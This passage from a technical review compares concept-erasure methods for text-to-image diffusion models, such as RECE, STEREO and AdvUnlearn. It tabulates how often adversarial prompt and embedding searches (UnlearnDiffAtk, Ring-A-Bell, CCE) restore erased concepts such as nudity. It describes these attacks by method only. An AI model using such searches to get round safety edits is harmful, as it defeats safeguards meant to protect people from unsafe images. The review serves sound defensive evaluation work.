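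The method stops after a number of rounds fixed in advance: three for nudity, two for a broader list of unsafe concepts, and one for styles and objects. To choose the number for nudity, Gong and colleagues ran five rounds and generated a picture from each derived embedding. The first three pictures showed nudity and the last two didn't, so they stopped after three to avoid needless damage. According to the *Model zoo of Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, they selected the round by validation performance and skipped the extra rounds for objects that UCE had already erased completely.

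### A second round in two dimensions

In the two-dimensional illustration of UCE, the target concept was (1, 0), its anchor (0, 1) and the preserved embedding (0.6, 0.8). After the edit, the input (−0.33, 1.33) still gave (1, 0). With λ at zero, RECE's search returns exactly this input. Adding it to the erase set and solving again from the original matrix gives

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
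| Row 1 | 0.24 | 0.195 |
| Row 2 | 0.76 | 0.805 |

The recovered output moves from (1, 0) to (0.18, 0.82), which is close to the anchor. But the preserved embedding now gives (0.30, 1.10), with its first component down from 0.6 to 0.30. The first edit had sent the concept's name exactly to the anchor, and it now moves slightly away from it, to (0.24, 0.76).

The two-dimensional example exaggerates this conflict, because one more constraint uses up little of a 768-dimensional embedding space. It also simplifies RECE, which starts from the current matrix and erases only the new embedding.

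Even after the second edit, an input of roughly (17.9, −16.9) still gives (1, 0). This input is about 25 times as long as the original embedding. With λ at 0.1, RECE's search would instead return (0.42, −0.10), whose output of (0.08, 0.24) contains little of the target concept. The real matrices behave similarly. More rounds may make a surviving embedding harder to reach, but one generally still exists, as it does after a single UCE edit. The clean pictures from the fourth and fifth rounds are therefore rather weak evidence that the concept had gone.

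### What RECE's extra rounds gained

Gong and colleagues counted exposed body parts in pictures from the 4,703 I2P prompts and timed each method on an Nvidia 3090. They computed FID against the original model's pictures instead of photographs, so the values are lower than in most other experiments:

| Method | Body parts detected | FID | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 646 | – | – |
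| ESD-u | 121 | 3.73 | 3,720 s |
| Concept Ablation | 95 | 7.87 | 1,400 s |
| UCE | 186 | 1.82 | 1.2 s |
| RECE | 66 | 2.82 | 3.4 s |

RECE and UCE change the same weights, about 2% of the U-Net, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of RECE's extra rounds of erasure. These rounds removed almost two-thirds of the nudity that UCE had left, worsened FID by one point and took about two seconds to compute.

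RECE cut detected female body parts from 204 in the original model to 8, but male ones only from 56 to 10. Gong and colleagues attribute this difference to the word "nudity". In 60 images that the original model generated from that word, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. RECE searches for an embedding that reproduces the original model's output for the word, so it tends to miss what the word seldom produced.

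The extra rounds also helped against adversarial prompts, though two prompt searches, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, still succeeded most of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 79.58% against UCE and 65.49% against RECE, and P4D's was 80.28% against UCE and 64.79% against RECE. Concept Ablation, which uses no adversarial search, did as well as RECE against UnlearnDiffAtk (65.49%) and slightly better against P4D (60.56%). RECE had a clearer advantage against Ring-A-Bell, whose success rate was 13.38%, compared with 33.10% for UCE and 25.35% for Concept Ablation. All three attacks produce text, so they did not test the methods against embeddings, the kind of input RECE searches for.

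Across the ten Imagenette classes, RECE lowered average recognition of the erased class from UCE's 2.6% to 0.3%, and accuracy on the other classes from 79.8% to 78.5%. Five classes needed no extra round. Of the rest, RECE did best on churches, where recognition fell from 8.4% to 2.0% without loss on other classes. For garbage trucks it fell from 14.8% to zero, but accuracy on the other classes dropped from 78.7% to 65.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the average loss. Gong and colleagues used the same weak penalty for both classes, so RECE's side effects are hard to predict from that setting alone.

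Damage can build up quickly when each edit starts from the result of the last. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities one after another. FID, again measured against the original model's pictures, reached 241.4 with UCE and 616.5 with RECE, and a detector recognised none of the 100 celebrities they meant to preserve. Erasing 100 celebrities in sequence is a far harsher test than three rounds for a single concept, so these results don't contradict RECE's own.

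Wu and colleagues identify repeated use of the same anchor as one cause, and the two-dimensional example has this problem too. The anchor wasn't on the preserve list, so the first edit changed its output from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). A later edit that aimed at this output would send its own target most of the way back to the first erased concept. Wu and colleagues' method, CEASE, adds the anchor to the embeddings that each edit must leave unchanged. When it detects interference, it also keeps new edits away from the main output directions of earlier edits.

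### Keeping the embeddings and discarding the model

In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) finish the search before they begin the final erasure. They call the first stage "search thoroughly enough" and the second "robustly erase once".

STEREO's first stage alternates between two steps. One fine-tunes the U-Net with a negative-prompt loss much like ESD's. The other freezes the result and uses textual inversion to learn a new word embedding that brings the concept back, using pictures of the concept generated by the original model. The next erasing step also targets that embedding. RECE can solve for its embedding because keys and values are linear in it, but STEREO must use gradient steps because its search runs through the whole U-Net. Each search takes fifteen times as many steps as each erasure. Srivatsan and colleagues list computing time among the method's limitations.

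They tried using the model from the end of the first stage, and it was badly damaged:

| Model, with nudity erased | CCE success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.73% | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| After the first erasure | 89.47% | 13.37 | 30.98 |
| After the last erasure | 54.73% | 50.32 | 22.76 |

Each round fine-tunes a model that the previous rounds have already degraded. CCE, an embedding search, still succeeded more than half the time after these rounds. STEREO therefore discards the edited weights, keeps the embeddings and starts the second stage from the original model. This assumes that embeddings found with the edited models also lead the original model towards the concept, because the second stage builds its training target from the original model's predictions.

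Let g(p) be what a prompt p adds to the original model's unconditional prediction. STEREO also splits this term into two perpendicular parts and rescales one of them, a detail left out here. The target is then

target = ε*(x_t) + (η − 1) [g(p_a) − (1/K) Σ_i g(p_i)]

where p_1 to p_K are the collected embeddings and p_a is an anchor prompt. The loss is ‖ε_θ(x_t, q) − target‖², with q chosen at random from the collected embeddings and the concept's name. Srivatsan and colleagues set η to 2, so the factor in front of the bracket is 1.

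Confusingly, the anchor prompts contain the target concept's name. A language model writes 200 of these prompts for each concept, placing the concept in varied surroundings, such as "parachute in the sky". Subtracting what "parachute" adds should leave roughly the sky, which corresponds to the anchor in other methods.

In the earlier numerical example, the unconditional prediction was (0.2, 0.1) and the concept's name added (0.3, −0.2). Suppose that an anchor prompt adds (0.5, −0.2) and that the collected embeddings add the same as the name on average. The target is

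(0.2, 0.1) + (0.5, −0.2) − (0.3, −0.2) = (0.4, 0.1)

ESD's target at η = 1 was (−0.1, 0.3), whereas Concept Ablation would aim for (0.4, 0.1) with the surroundings as its anchor. Real prompts don't combine this exactly, so some of the concept may remain in the target, or the subtraction may remove too much.

### What the anchors and the embeddings contribute

Srivatsan and colleagues tested nudity erasure on 95 I2P prompts:

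| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| ESD | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% | 14.49 | 31.32 |
| RECE | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% | 14.90 | 30.94 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 15.84 | 29.27 |
| STEREO | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 | 30.23 |

AdvUnlearn did slightly better against the two tests that produce text, but STEREO did much better against CCE. CCE somewhat favours STEREO because both use textual inversion, although Srivatsan and colleagues used different pictures for training and testing.

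STEREO also resisted CCE best for other targets. CCE restored Van Gogh's style in 17.00% of STEREO's pictures, compared with 51.80% for AdvUnlearn and 55.20% for RECE. (*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a different set-up and measured 4% for STEREO and 40% for RECE.) For the tench, the rates were 9.78% for STEREO and over 90% for the other two. But STEREO had the worst FID of the three in both tests. For the tench, it was 16.49, against 14.70 for AdvUnlearn and 13.77 for RECE. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a competing method, likewise reports that STEREO trades image quality for resistance to CCE.

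To see what the second-stage loss adds, Srivatsan and colleagues trained on the same collected embeddings with two older losses:

| Loss in the second stage | CCE success rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD's | 35.78% | 38.06 | 26.25 |
| Concept Ablation's | 86.31% | 19.85 | 29.93 |
| STEREO's | 4.21% | 15.07 | 30.23 |

ESD's loss has no anchor, so the 23-point difference in FID between the first and last rows is the closest available measure of how much the anchors help preservation. (The paper's other tables give STEREO's FID as 15.70.) It probably overstates their effect, because STEREO's loss also gives every adversarial embedding the same target for a given noisy picture and anchor prompt, whereas ESD's gives each its own. That shared target may also help explain why STEREO resisted CCE better, since preserving the surroundings wouldn't be enough to do that. Concept Ablation's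 loss has a destination but no negative guidance, and it left the model just as vulnerable to CCE as ordinary ESD, at 86.31%.

A further experiment varied the number of adversarial embeddings in the second stage:

| Adversarial embeddings | CCE success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.31% | 11.58 |
| 1 | 8.42% | 13.09 |
| 2 | 4.21% | 15.70 |

With no adversarial embeddings, the method is an anchored negative-prompt loss that uses only the word "nudity". CCE's success rate against this version was 46.31%, compared with 86.31% against ESD. This matched RECE's rate without any search. The first embedding brought most of the remaining improvement. On 95 prompts, the results with one and two embeddings differ by only four pictures, and the second embedding raised FID by another 2.6 points.

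### Iterative and joint search

These methods differ in when they search as well as in how:

| Method | When the search runs | How it finds an embedding | What the final edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | After each complete edit, for one to three rounds | Solves an equation | Cross-attention keys and values |
| STEREO | Between erasures in the first stage | Gradient steps | Cross-attention for styles, the other U-Net layers for nudity and objects |
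| AdvUnlearn | In every training step | Gradient steps | Text encoder |

AdvUnlearn's joint search always runs on the current weights, so it can find and erase inputs that start producing the concept only after others are erased. STEREO doesn't search its final model. It uses embeddings found on earlier models that it then discards, so only later tests can show whether the second stage made new inputs produce the concept. Discarding those models does keep the first stage's damage out of the final one.

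RECE does search its current weights, but only a few times and only for an embedding that reproduces the old keys and values. An embedding could also restore the concept through different keys and values, as long as the U-Net's noise predictions led to the same kind of picture. Textual inversion can find such an embedding because it optimises those predictions directly. This may partly explain why CCE still succeeded against RECE nearly half the time.

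Methods that search the same way can erase differently. PARSE (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026, *To Erase, or Not to Erase*) finds embeddings by textual inversion, as STEREO does, but edits the cross-attention values in closed form. It removes from each embedding the part that overlaps with concepts to keep or with directions already erased, and makes a further edit only if enough of the embedding remains. In the two-dimensional example nothing would remain, because the preserved embedding and the first erased direction already span the space, so PARSE would skip the second round that damaged the preserved embedding.

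A method can therefore be both heuristic and adversarial. It is heuristic because of its target, which may be an anchor's output or a negatively guided prediction, and adversarial because it searches for some of the inputs it erases. Wu and colleagues group RECE with UCE and MACE as an editing method, while Srivatsan and colleagues group it with RACE and AdvUnlearn as an adversarially robust one, and both are correct. Without its extra rounds, RECE is UCE. STEREO's search can also be used without the rest of the method. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that adding STEREO's first stage can make its own method more robust, and that SuMa also uses that stage.

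Comparing versions of a method with and without a search gives the clearest evidence of what the search adds. RECE adds a search to UCE, and in the STEREO paper's nudity test it lowered the CCE attack's success rate from 70.52% of prompts to 46.31%, a reduction of 24 percentage points. Adding two adversarial embeddings to STEREO's second stage reduced the rate by 42 points.

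## What erased models still produce on ordinary and indirect prompts

Adversarial searches such as CCE look for inputs that an ordinary user would never supply, but an erased concept can also return from a synonym, a description or a detailed prompt that somebody wrote without looking for a weakness. Several benchmarks measure how often that happens, and most also check how much an edit damages the model's other outputs.

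### Erasing too little and erasing too much

After a developer erases "cat", the edited model may still draw a Siamese cat and may also damage pictures of dogs, as Xue and colleagues show with sample pictures in the CRCE paper. The Siamese cat is a case of under-erasure, in which the edit breaks the link between one word and its picture but other wordings still produce it. The damaged dog is a case of over-erasure.

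A single edit can make both mistakes because distance between text embeddings doesn't reliably reflect difference in meaning. Xue and colleagues found that in CLIP's embedding space "dog" is 0.419 from "cat" and 0.466 from "pig", but 0.533 from "service dog" and 0.539 from "guide dog". An edit that affected everything within a fixed distance of "dog" couldn't include "guide dog" without also including "cat" and "pig". Real edits don't spread evenly in all directions, but widening one to catch more wordings still tends to put neighbouring concepts at risk.

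### Names, synonyms and descriptions

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods on 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 brand logos and seven types of unsafe content. For each concept, a language model wrote five short and five long descriptions that avoid its name. One description of a dog begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". The language model also supplied ten synonyms or other names for each object and type of unsafe content. The study generated 30 pictures from every prompt and checked them with a classifier suited to each kind of concept.

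EMMA's score is the share of pictures without the concept. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share in which the classifier still found the concept, shown here for objects:

| Model | Name | Synonyms | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 83.5% | 59.4% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
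| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

After erasure with MACE, the model almost never drew an object when the prompt named it, but still drew it for nearly 30% of long descriptions. The original model also draws objects less reliably from descriptions, so the fairer measure is each erased model's rate as a percentage of the original's. When prompts named the object, this was 11% for ESD, 18% for UCE and 1% for MACE. With long descriptions, it was 50% for ESD, 34% for UCE and 38% for MACE.

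Wei and colleagues write that ESD and UCE do best on indirect prompts, but ESD left more objects than UCE or MACE on both lengths of description. They describe ESD as an edit to cross-attention, which suggests they ran ESD-x. ESD-u, which edits layers that receive no text, might have done better on descriptions. Xue and colleagues chose ESD-x for their comparison because ESD-u damaged too many neighbouring concepts in preliminary tests.

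EMMA's descriptions are a weak test of celebrity erasure, because the original model produced a recognisable likeness from only 4.0% of short descriptions and 7.5% of long ones. They are a better test for unsafe content, which the original model produced from 39.4% of long descriptions. That rate fell only to 29.3% with ESD, 33.3% with UCE and 34.5% with MACE.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, used longer and more varied prompts, on the grounds that real users add detail to get better pictures. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts, combining up to three attributes of the concept in each. The concepts are ten celebrities, ten styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. Moon and colleagues left out everyday objects because few developers would want to erase something as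 general as cars. They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The concept appeared in these shares of pictures:

| Model | Celebrities | Styles | Intellectual property | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 41.3% | 33.0% | 43.8% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 34.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 36.3% | 3.4% | 60.3% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 34.4% |
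| Receler | 0.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 27.2% |

UCE removed celebrities almost completely but hardly reduced unsafe content. Moon and colleagues suspect that unsafe content is hard to erase because so many words lead to it, whereas a celebrity has essentially one name. Receler, which trains on adversarial embeddings, left the least of the erased concepts in every category except celebrities, but more than a quarter of its pictures from the unsafe prompts still showed unsafe content.

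Moon and colleagues also translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. Erased models generally produced the target concept less often from the translated prompts, partly because the original model responds less well to those languages. The original model's average rate fell from 64.9% in English to 48.9%, while ESD's fell from 14.3% to 6.9% and Receler's from 8.6% to 2.8%. However, Concept Ablation's rate for celebrities rose from 2.2% to 12.8%, and MACE produced unsafe content from 35.4% of translated prompts, slightly more than the original model's 32.2%.

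UCE can fail even when a prompt names the erased concept directly. In the PARSE paper, Saha and colleagues found no garbage trucks after erasure with UCE, but they still found nudity in 23.41% of pictures and Van Gogh's style in 65.02%. ESD, RACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO stayed below 5% on all three concepts, so direct prompts barely distinguish the adversarially trained methods from ordinary ESD.

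EraseBench (Amara and colleagues, 2025) also tests paraphrases. According to Wei and colleagues, it covers fewer than 33 objects, 15 styles and 12 kinds of unsafe content, and its synonyms are only a few words long, such as "boxing" or "physical combat" for "fight". It also tests concepts related to the target, such as a broader category and its members. Saha and colleagues tested 15 methods on neighbouring concepts, CCE, UnlearnDiffAtk and EraseBench's paraphrases. They describe ESD, UCE, RECE and Receler as broadly vulnerable across the four tests.

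### Broader and narrower concepts

Erasing "car" from a model should also stop it from producing a red car or a small metallic one, since people rarely ask for just "a car". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called SEE to test this. SEE combines each of 79 COCO objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, including the bare name, and 5,056 in all. Each model generates four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 in total.

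The benchmark tests whether a method erases an object and all its variants while preserving everything else. The rates below come from CLIP. SPM, a 2024 method, trains a small adapter for each concept.

| Model | Erased objects and variants recognised | Preserved concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
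| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

Every method still drew the target or a variant in at least 23% of pictures. AdvUnlearn erased eight percentage points more than ESD and preserved about as much, so its advantage isn't limited to adversarial prompts. But it still drew the target or a variant about a quarter of the time, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it on only 4% to 14% of prompts for four other objects. The attack tests also used different detectors, but the comparison suggests that a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that a method erases ordinary variants well. RECE's extra rounds erased seven points more than UCE but preserved nine points less.

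Erasing a broad category worked worst. Members of the erased category still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories, although a model edited to erase "vehicle", for example, should in principle no longer draw cars. Erasing the members one after another removed the category better than erasing them all at once or erasing only the category's name.

SEE also showed that erasing an object can shift its attributes to another object, which counting objects would not detect. For example, after "couch" is erased, a model prompted for a blue couch and a potted plant may draw a blue plant. Saha and colleagues report that this kind of leakage increased by 17.13% to 26.08%, depending on the method.

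### What happens to the neighbours

In SEE, Saha and colleagues found that erasure did the most damage to concepts closest to the target, whether they measured closeness by embedding similarity or by the number of changed attributes. For example, erasing "red car" damaged pictures of red buses. EMMA's results for objects fit this pattern. Wei and colleagues compared 15 random objects with the five that a language model chose as most similar to the target. The original model drew both groups equally well, at about 94%. ESD drew 87.8% of the random objects and 74.6% of the similar ones. The figures were 93.4% and 86.0% for UCE, and 91.6% and 79.4% for MACE.

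Moon and colleagues chose neighbours automatically. For each target they took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rates as closest to it, and generated ten pictures of each. Some of these words share only a colour or a shape with the target. When the target was Pikachu, they included "banana":

| Prompted word | Original | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 90% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
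| Banana | 80% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Lemon | 90% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Yellow bird | 100% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 10% |

Each cell covers only ten pictures, so small differences aren't meaningful, but Receler's results are consistently poor. In the sample pictures, MACE drew bananas in the wrong colour, apparently because erasing Pikachu also erased some of the yellow associated with it.

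Receler also did worst at drawing the rest of a prompt that mentions the target. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, found 49.7% of the other requested items in Receler's pictures, 56.4% in the original model's and 60.1% in Concept Ablation's. Moon and colleagues suggest that Concept Ablation could beat the original because the remaining items are easier to draw when the model doesn't also have to fit in the target.

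### Agents that look for failures

A fixed list of prompts can't cover every way an erased concept might return. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a group of language models design the tests. One agent uses summaries of earlier research to propose how a particular edited model might still produce the target, another criticises the hypothesis, and a third writes code to test it. A detector checks the pictures, and the results feed into the next hypothesis. The agents aren't limited to ordinary prompts, so this test is broader than EMMA or SEE.

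The researchers used ten concepts, including airplanes and violence, with ten hypotheses for each concept and ten pictures per hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as successful if at least one of its pictures showed the concept.

| Model | Hypotheses that exposed a failure | Hypotheses that ran successfully |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, 100 epochs | 69% | 84% |
| ESD, 200 epochs | 68% | 92% |
| ESD, 500 epochs | 39% | 71% |
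| SPM | 68% | 96% |
| UCE | 57% | 100% |
| SalUn | 50% | 94% |
| MACE | 34% | 73% |

Longer ESD training made failures harder to find, but only after 200 epochs. The drop in success rate overstates the gain, because more of the agents' code failed to run against the model after 500 epochs. Counting only the hypotheses that ran, the success rate falls from about 82% to 55%, and the gap between SPM and MACE narrows to roughly 71% against 47%. This correction is uncertain because, for dogs after 500 epochs, the paper lists a success rate of 50% and an execution rate of 30%, which can't both be right if they count the same hypotheses. The test also counts only returns of the target, so it can't show whether longer training removed more of the concept or damaged the model more widely.

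The averages combine very different results for different concepts. Against UCE, every hypothesis about nudity succeeded and none about Mickey Mouse or Superman did. After 200 epochs of ESD, synonyms and descriptions that a language model generated without feedback brought back airplanes in 94% of pictures, dogs in 90%, Van Gogh's style in 32% and Mickey Mouse in none. Part of this difference is unrelated to erasure. In the CRCE tests, the unedited model drew the right object from 91.60% of held-out synonyms and descriptions, but the right fictional character from only 30.13%.

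### Where the rankings agree and conflict

The choice of concepts explains most of the disagreement about which method erases best. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, which tests no objects, ranks ESD first among the three main methods. Averaged over its four categories, the target appeared in 14.3% of pictures after ESD, 14.8% after MACE and 25.0% after UCE. UCE's high average comes from styles and unsafe content; on celebrities and intellectual property, it left less than ESD did. ESD came last of the three on EMMA's descriptions of objects, in SEE, and on CRCE's held-out expressions for objects, where UCE left 8.40%, MACE 9.05% and ESD-x 39.92%.

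EMMA includes both kinds of concept and confirms the split. When prompts named a style, it still appeared in 1.7% of pictures from ESD, 3.6% from MACE and 4.7% from UCE. When prompts used synonyms for unsafe content, the methods ranked in the same order, at 19.5%, 31.7% and 41.8%. SPM's ranking is also fairly stable. It came last on both measures in SEE, and the agents found failures in it about as easily as in ESD after 200 epochs.

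Preservation is harder to reconcile. These are the shares of neighbouring or other concepts that each edited model still drew:

| Model | EMMA, similar objects | Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, closest words | SEE, all other concepts | CRCE, held-out neighbours of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 59.2% | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| ESD | 74.6% | 26.0% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| UCE | 86.0% | 53.5% | 66.9% | 14.6% |
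| MACE | 79.4% | 30.6% | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Receler | – | 31.6% | – | 8.7% |

UCE preserved the most in three of the four comparisons, yet in the CRCE paper it erased most neighbouring concepts. The choice of detector probably doesn't explain the difference. CRCE used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to give yes-or-no answers. Saha and colleagues used its successor in the same way, as one of four detectors in SEE, and measured 67.5% preservation for UCE. All four detectors gave the same rankings of the six methods for both erasure and preservation, although some gaps between methods were smaller than the variation within a single detector's results.

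The kind of concept doesn't explain the conflict either. In the CRCE tests UCE also kept only 5.00% of neighbouring celebrities, while in EMMA it kept 81.4%, close to the original model's 82.2%. That leaves how each group ran UCE, including the anchors, the preserve list and the weight given to each. UCE also erased more in the CRCE tests, leaving named objects in 1.27% of pictures, compared with 17.4% in EMMA. A stronger edit in the CRCE tests would produce both the fuller erasure and the greater loss of neighbouring concepts.

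Styles show a similar trade-off. In the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, UCE left erased styles in 36.3% of pictures and did almost no damage to neighbouring words. In EMMA, it left erased styles in only 4.7% of pictures, but recognition of other, randomly chosen styles fell from 67.5% to 39.7%. The two tests use different kinds of neighbours, so the comparison isn't exact.

Concept Ablation's results vary even more. It left named objects in 83.5% of pictures in EMMA, but Bui and colleagues found the erased classes in only 1.6% of pictures when they used it to erase five Imagenette classes at once. A benchmark score applies to a method with particular settings, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold for another group's version of the same method.

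Averaging over many criteria can also mislead. UCE had the best average rank in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, ahead of Receler, but came sixth of seven at removing the target. The average gives speed and picture quality as much weight as erasure.

Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) also say in *eval-unlearn* that methods are hard to compare because datasets, metrics and settings differ. Their software runs twelve methods through the same nine measures, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and records the settings of every run. This should let readers check whether two methods' results differ because of the methods themselves or because of how strongly each was applied.

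## Attack success rates and what robustness costs

Automated searches can find inputs that no list of synonyms or descriptions would contain. The results depend on what the search can vary. UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell search for words, while CCE searches for the embedding of one artificial word.

### Words and embeddings

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) lists results for all three tests on models edited to erase nudity. The paper's own method, also called BARRIER, uses no adversarial inputs in training.

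| Model | No search | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% |
| UCE | 20.00% | 70.52% | 35.78% | 70.52% |
| MACE | 6.31% | 41.93% | 5.26% | 66.31% |
| RECE | 4.21% | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% |

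AdvUnlearn and STEREO differ by less than one percentage point under UnlearnDiffAtk but by 62 points under CCE.

The likely reason is that the two methods trained on different inputs, though the table doesn't isolate the effect of those inputs. AdvUnlearn searches for embeddings near the concept's name, whereas CCE learns its embedding from pictures, and that embedding can be far from the name. STEREO trains on embeddings learned from pictures in much the same way as CCE's.

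The gap could instead arise because AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder while STEREO edits the U-Net. RACE helps separate these explanations, because it edits the U-Net but trains on embeddings near the name. In the PARSE paper, Saha and colleagues found that CCE restored nudity in 84.01% of attempts with RACE, so editing the U-Net is evidently not enough to prevent this attack.

A method can also resist CCE without training on CCE's kind of input. BARRIER held CCE to a 13.68% success rate without any adversarial search, but did much worse against UnlearnDiffAtk. A low rate under an embedding search therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate under a prompt search, even though every prompt corresponds to some list of embeddings. CCE learns only one artificial word, so it can miss inputs that a prompt search finds.

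The table's figures for the original model, ESD, RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO match those in the STEREO paper to the last digit. Miksa and colleagues evidently reprinted them and tested BARRIER under the same set-up, so the table is not an independent check on the STEREO paper. They also list the same FID and CLIP score for UCE as for ESD (14.49 and 31.32), which is probably a copying error, since another table in their paper gives UCE 14.07 and 30.85.

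### Nudity, a style and an object

Saha and colleagues compared more methods and also erased Van Gogh's style and garbage trucks. In this table, "prompt" means UnlearnDiffAtk and "embedding" means CCE:

| Model | Nudity: prompt | Nudity: embedding | Van Gogh: prompt | Van Gogh: embedding | Garbage truck: prompt | Garbage truck: embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.15% | 84.85% | 83.00% | 65.50% | 92.01% | 97.14% |
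| ESD | 44.21% | 86.14% | 35.87% | 27.20% | 40.02% | 93.81% |
| Concept Ablation | 26.98% | 67.02% | 30.04% | 55.60% | 3.10% | 92.72% |
| UCE | 70.86% | 71.23% | 89.88% | 76.60% | 16.83% | 92.10% |
| RACE | 32.17% | 84.01% | 2.76% | 95.50% | 15.90% | 92.70% |
| RECE | 54.01% | 46.79% | 64.53% | 55.30% | 27.13% | 92.74% |
| AdvUnlearn | 5.42% | 67.68% | 3.98% | 54.88% | 2.03% | 91.32% |
| STEREO | 5.41% | 5.43% | 0.00% | 16.89% | 0.00% | 9.76% |
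| PARSE | 5.41% | 3.41% | 0.00% | 6.02% | 0.00% | 8.58% |

The difference between UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE is clearest for garbage trucks. When a prompt named the object, ESD generated it in 3.20% of images and the other methods never did. UnlearnDiffAtk restored it in at most 40.02% of attempts. CCE restored it more than 90% of the time with every method except STEREO and PARSE, which both erase embeddings found by textual inversion. CCE also uses textual inversion, so it favours these two methods. Their low rates under UnlearnDiffAtk are stronger evidence of robustness, because neither method uses UnlearnDiffAtk's search during erasure.

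Concept Ablation did surprisingly well against the prompt search for a method without adversarial training. Its attack success rate for nudity was 26.98%, compared with 37.89% for BARRIER. The two rates come from different papers, so the ranking is uncertain. Miksa and colleagues describe BARRIER's rate as the lowest among methods without adversarial training, but their table doesn't include Concept Ablation.

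Oddly, the Van Gogh style was sometimes easier to produce from models edited to erase it than from the unedited model. CCE produced the style in 95.50% of attempts on RACE's model, compared with 65.50% on the unedited model, and UCE's rates were also higher than the unedited model's under both tests. The searches may vary a good deal from run to run, or these edits may have made it easier to learn a new word for the style. In either case, small differences between methods in this table mean little.

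### Why published rates disagree

The following table compares rates for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk from four papers:

| Model | Miksa and colleagues | Saha and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.27% | 82.15% | 100% | – |
| ESD | 43.15% | 44.21% | 80.00% | 92% |
| UCE | 70.52% | 70.86% | – | 92% |
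| RECE | 53.08% | 54.01% | 65.49% | – |
| RACE | – | 32.17% | 47.00% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40% | 5.42% | 21.13% | – |
| STEREO | 4.21% | 5.41% | 30.99% | 8% |

The first two columns agree closely for edited models, but the S-GRACE paper by Yin and colleagues reports much higher rates. It gives 30.99% for STEREO, more than seven times the 4.21% in the BARRIER paper.

Several differences in method could contribute. Yin and colleagues used 142 prompts from I2P, and the STEREO paper used 95. Both detected nudity with NudeNet, which gives each detection a confidence score. Yin and colleagues counted a picture if NudeNet found any exposed body part with a confidence of at least 0.45. Miksa and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 when they counted body parts on the full I2P set, which excludes more doubtful detections. Yin and colleagues' test was also easier to fail before any search, because the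 unedited model produced nudity on 92.25% of their prompts, compared with 74.73% in the BARRIER table.

The looser detector probably doesn't explain most of STEREO's gap. It should have raised STEREO's other rates too, but Yin and colleagues measured 3.52% without a prompt search and 5.63% under CCE, close to the 1.05% and 4.21% in the BARRIER table. The large difference appears only under prompt searches. Another prompt search, P4D, succeeded against STEREO in 29.58% of attempts.

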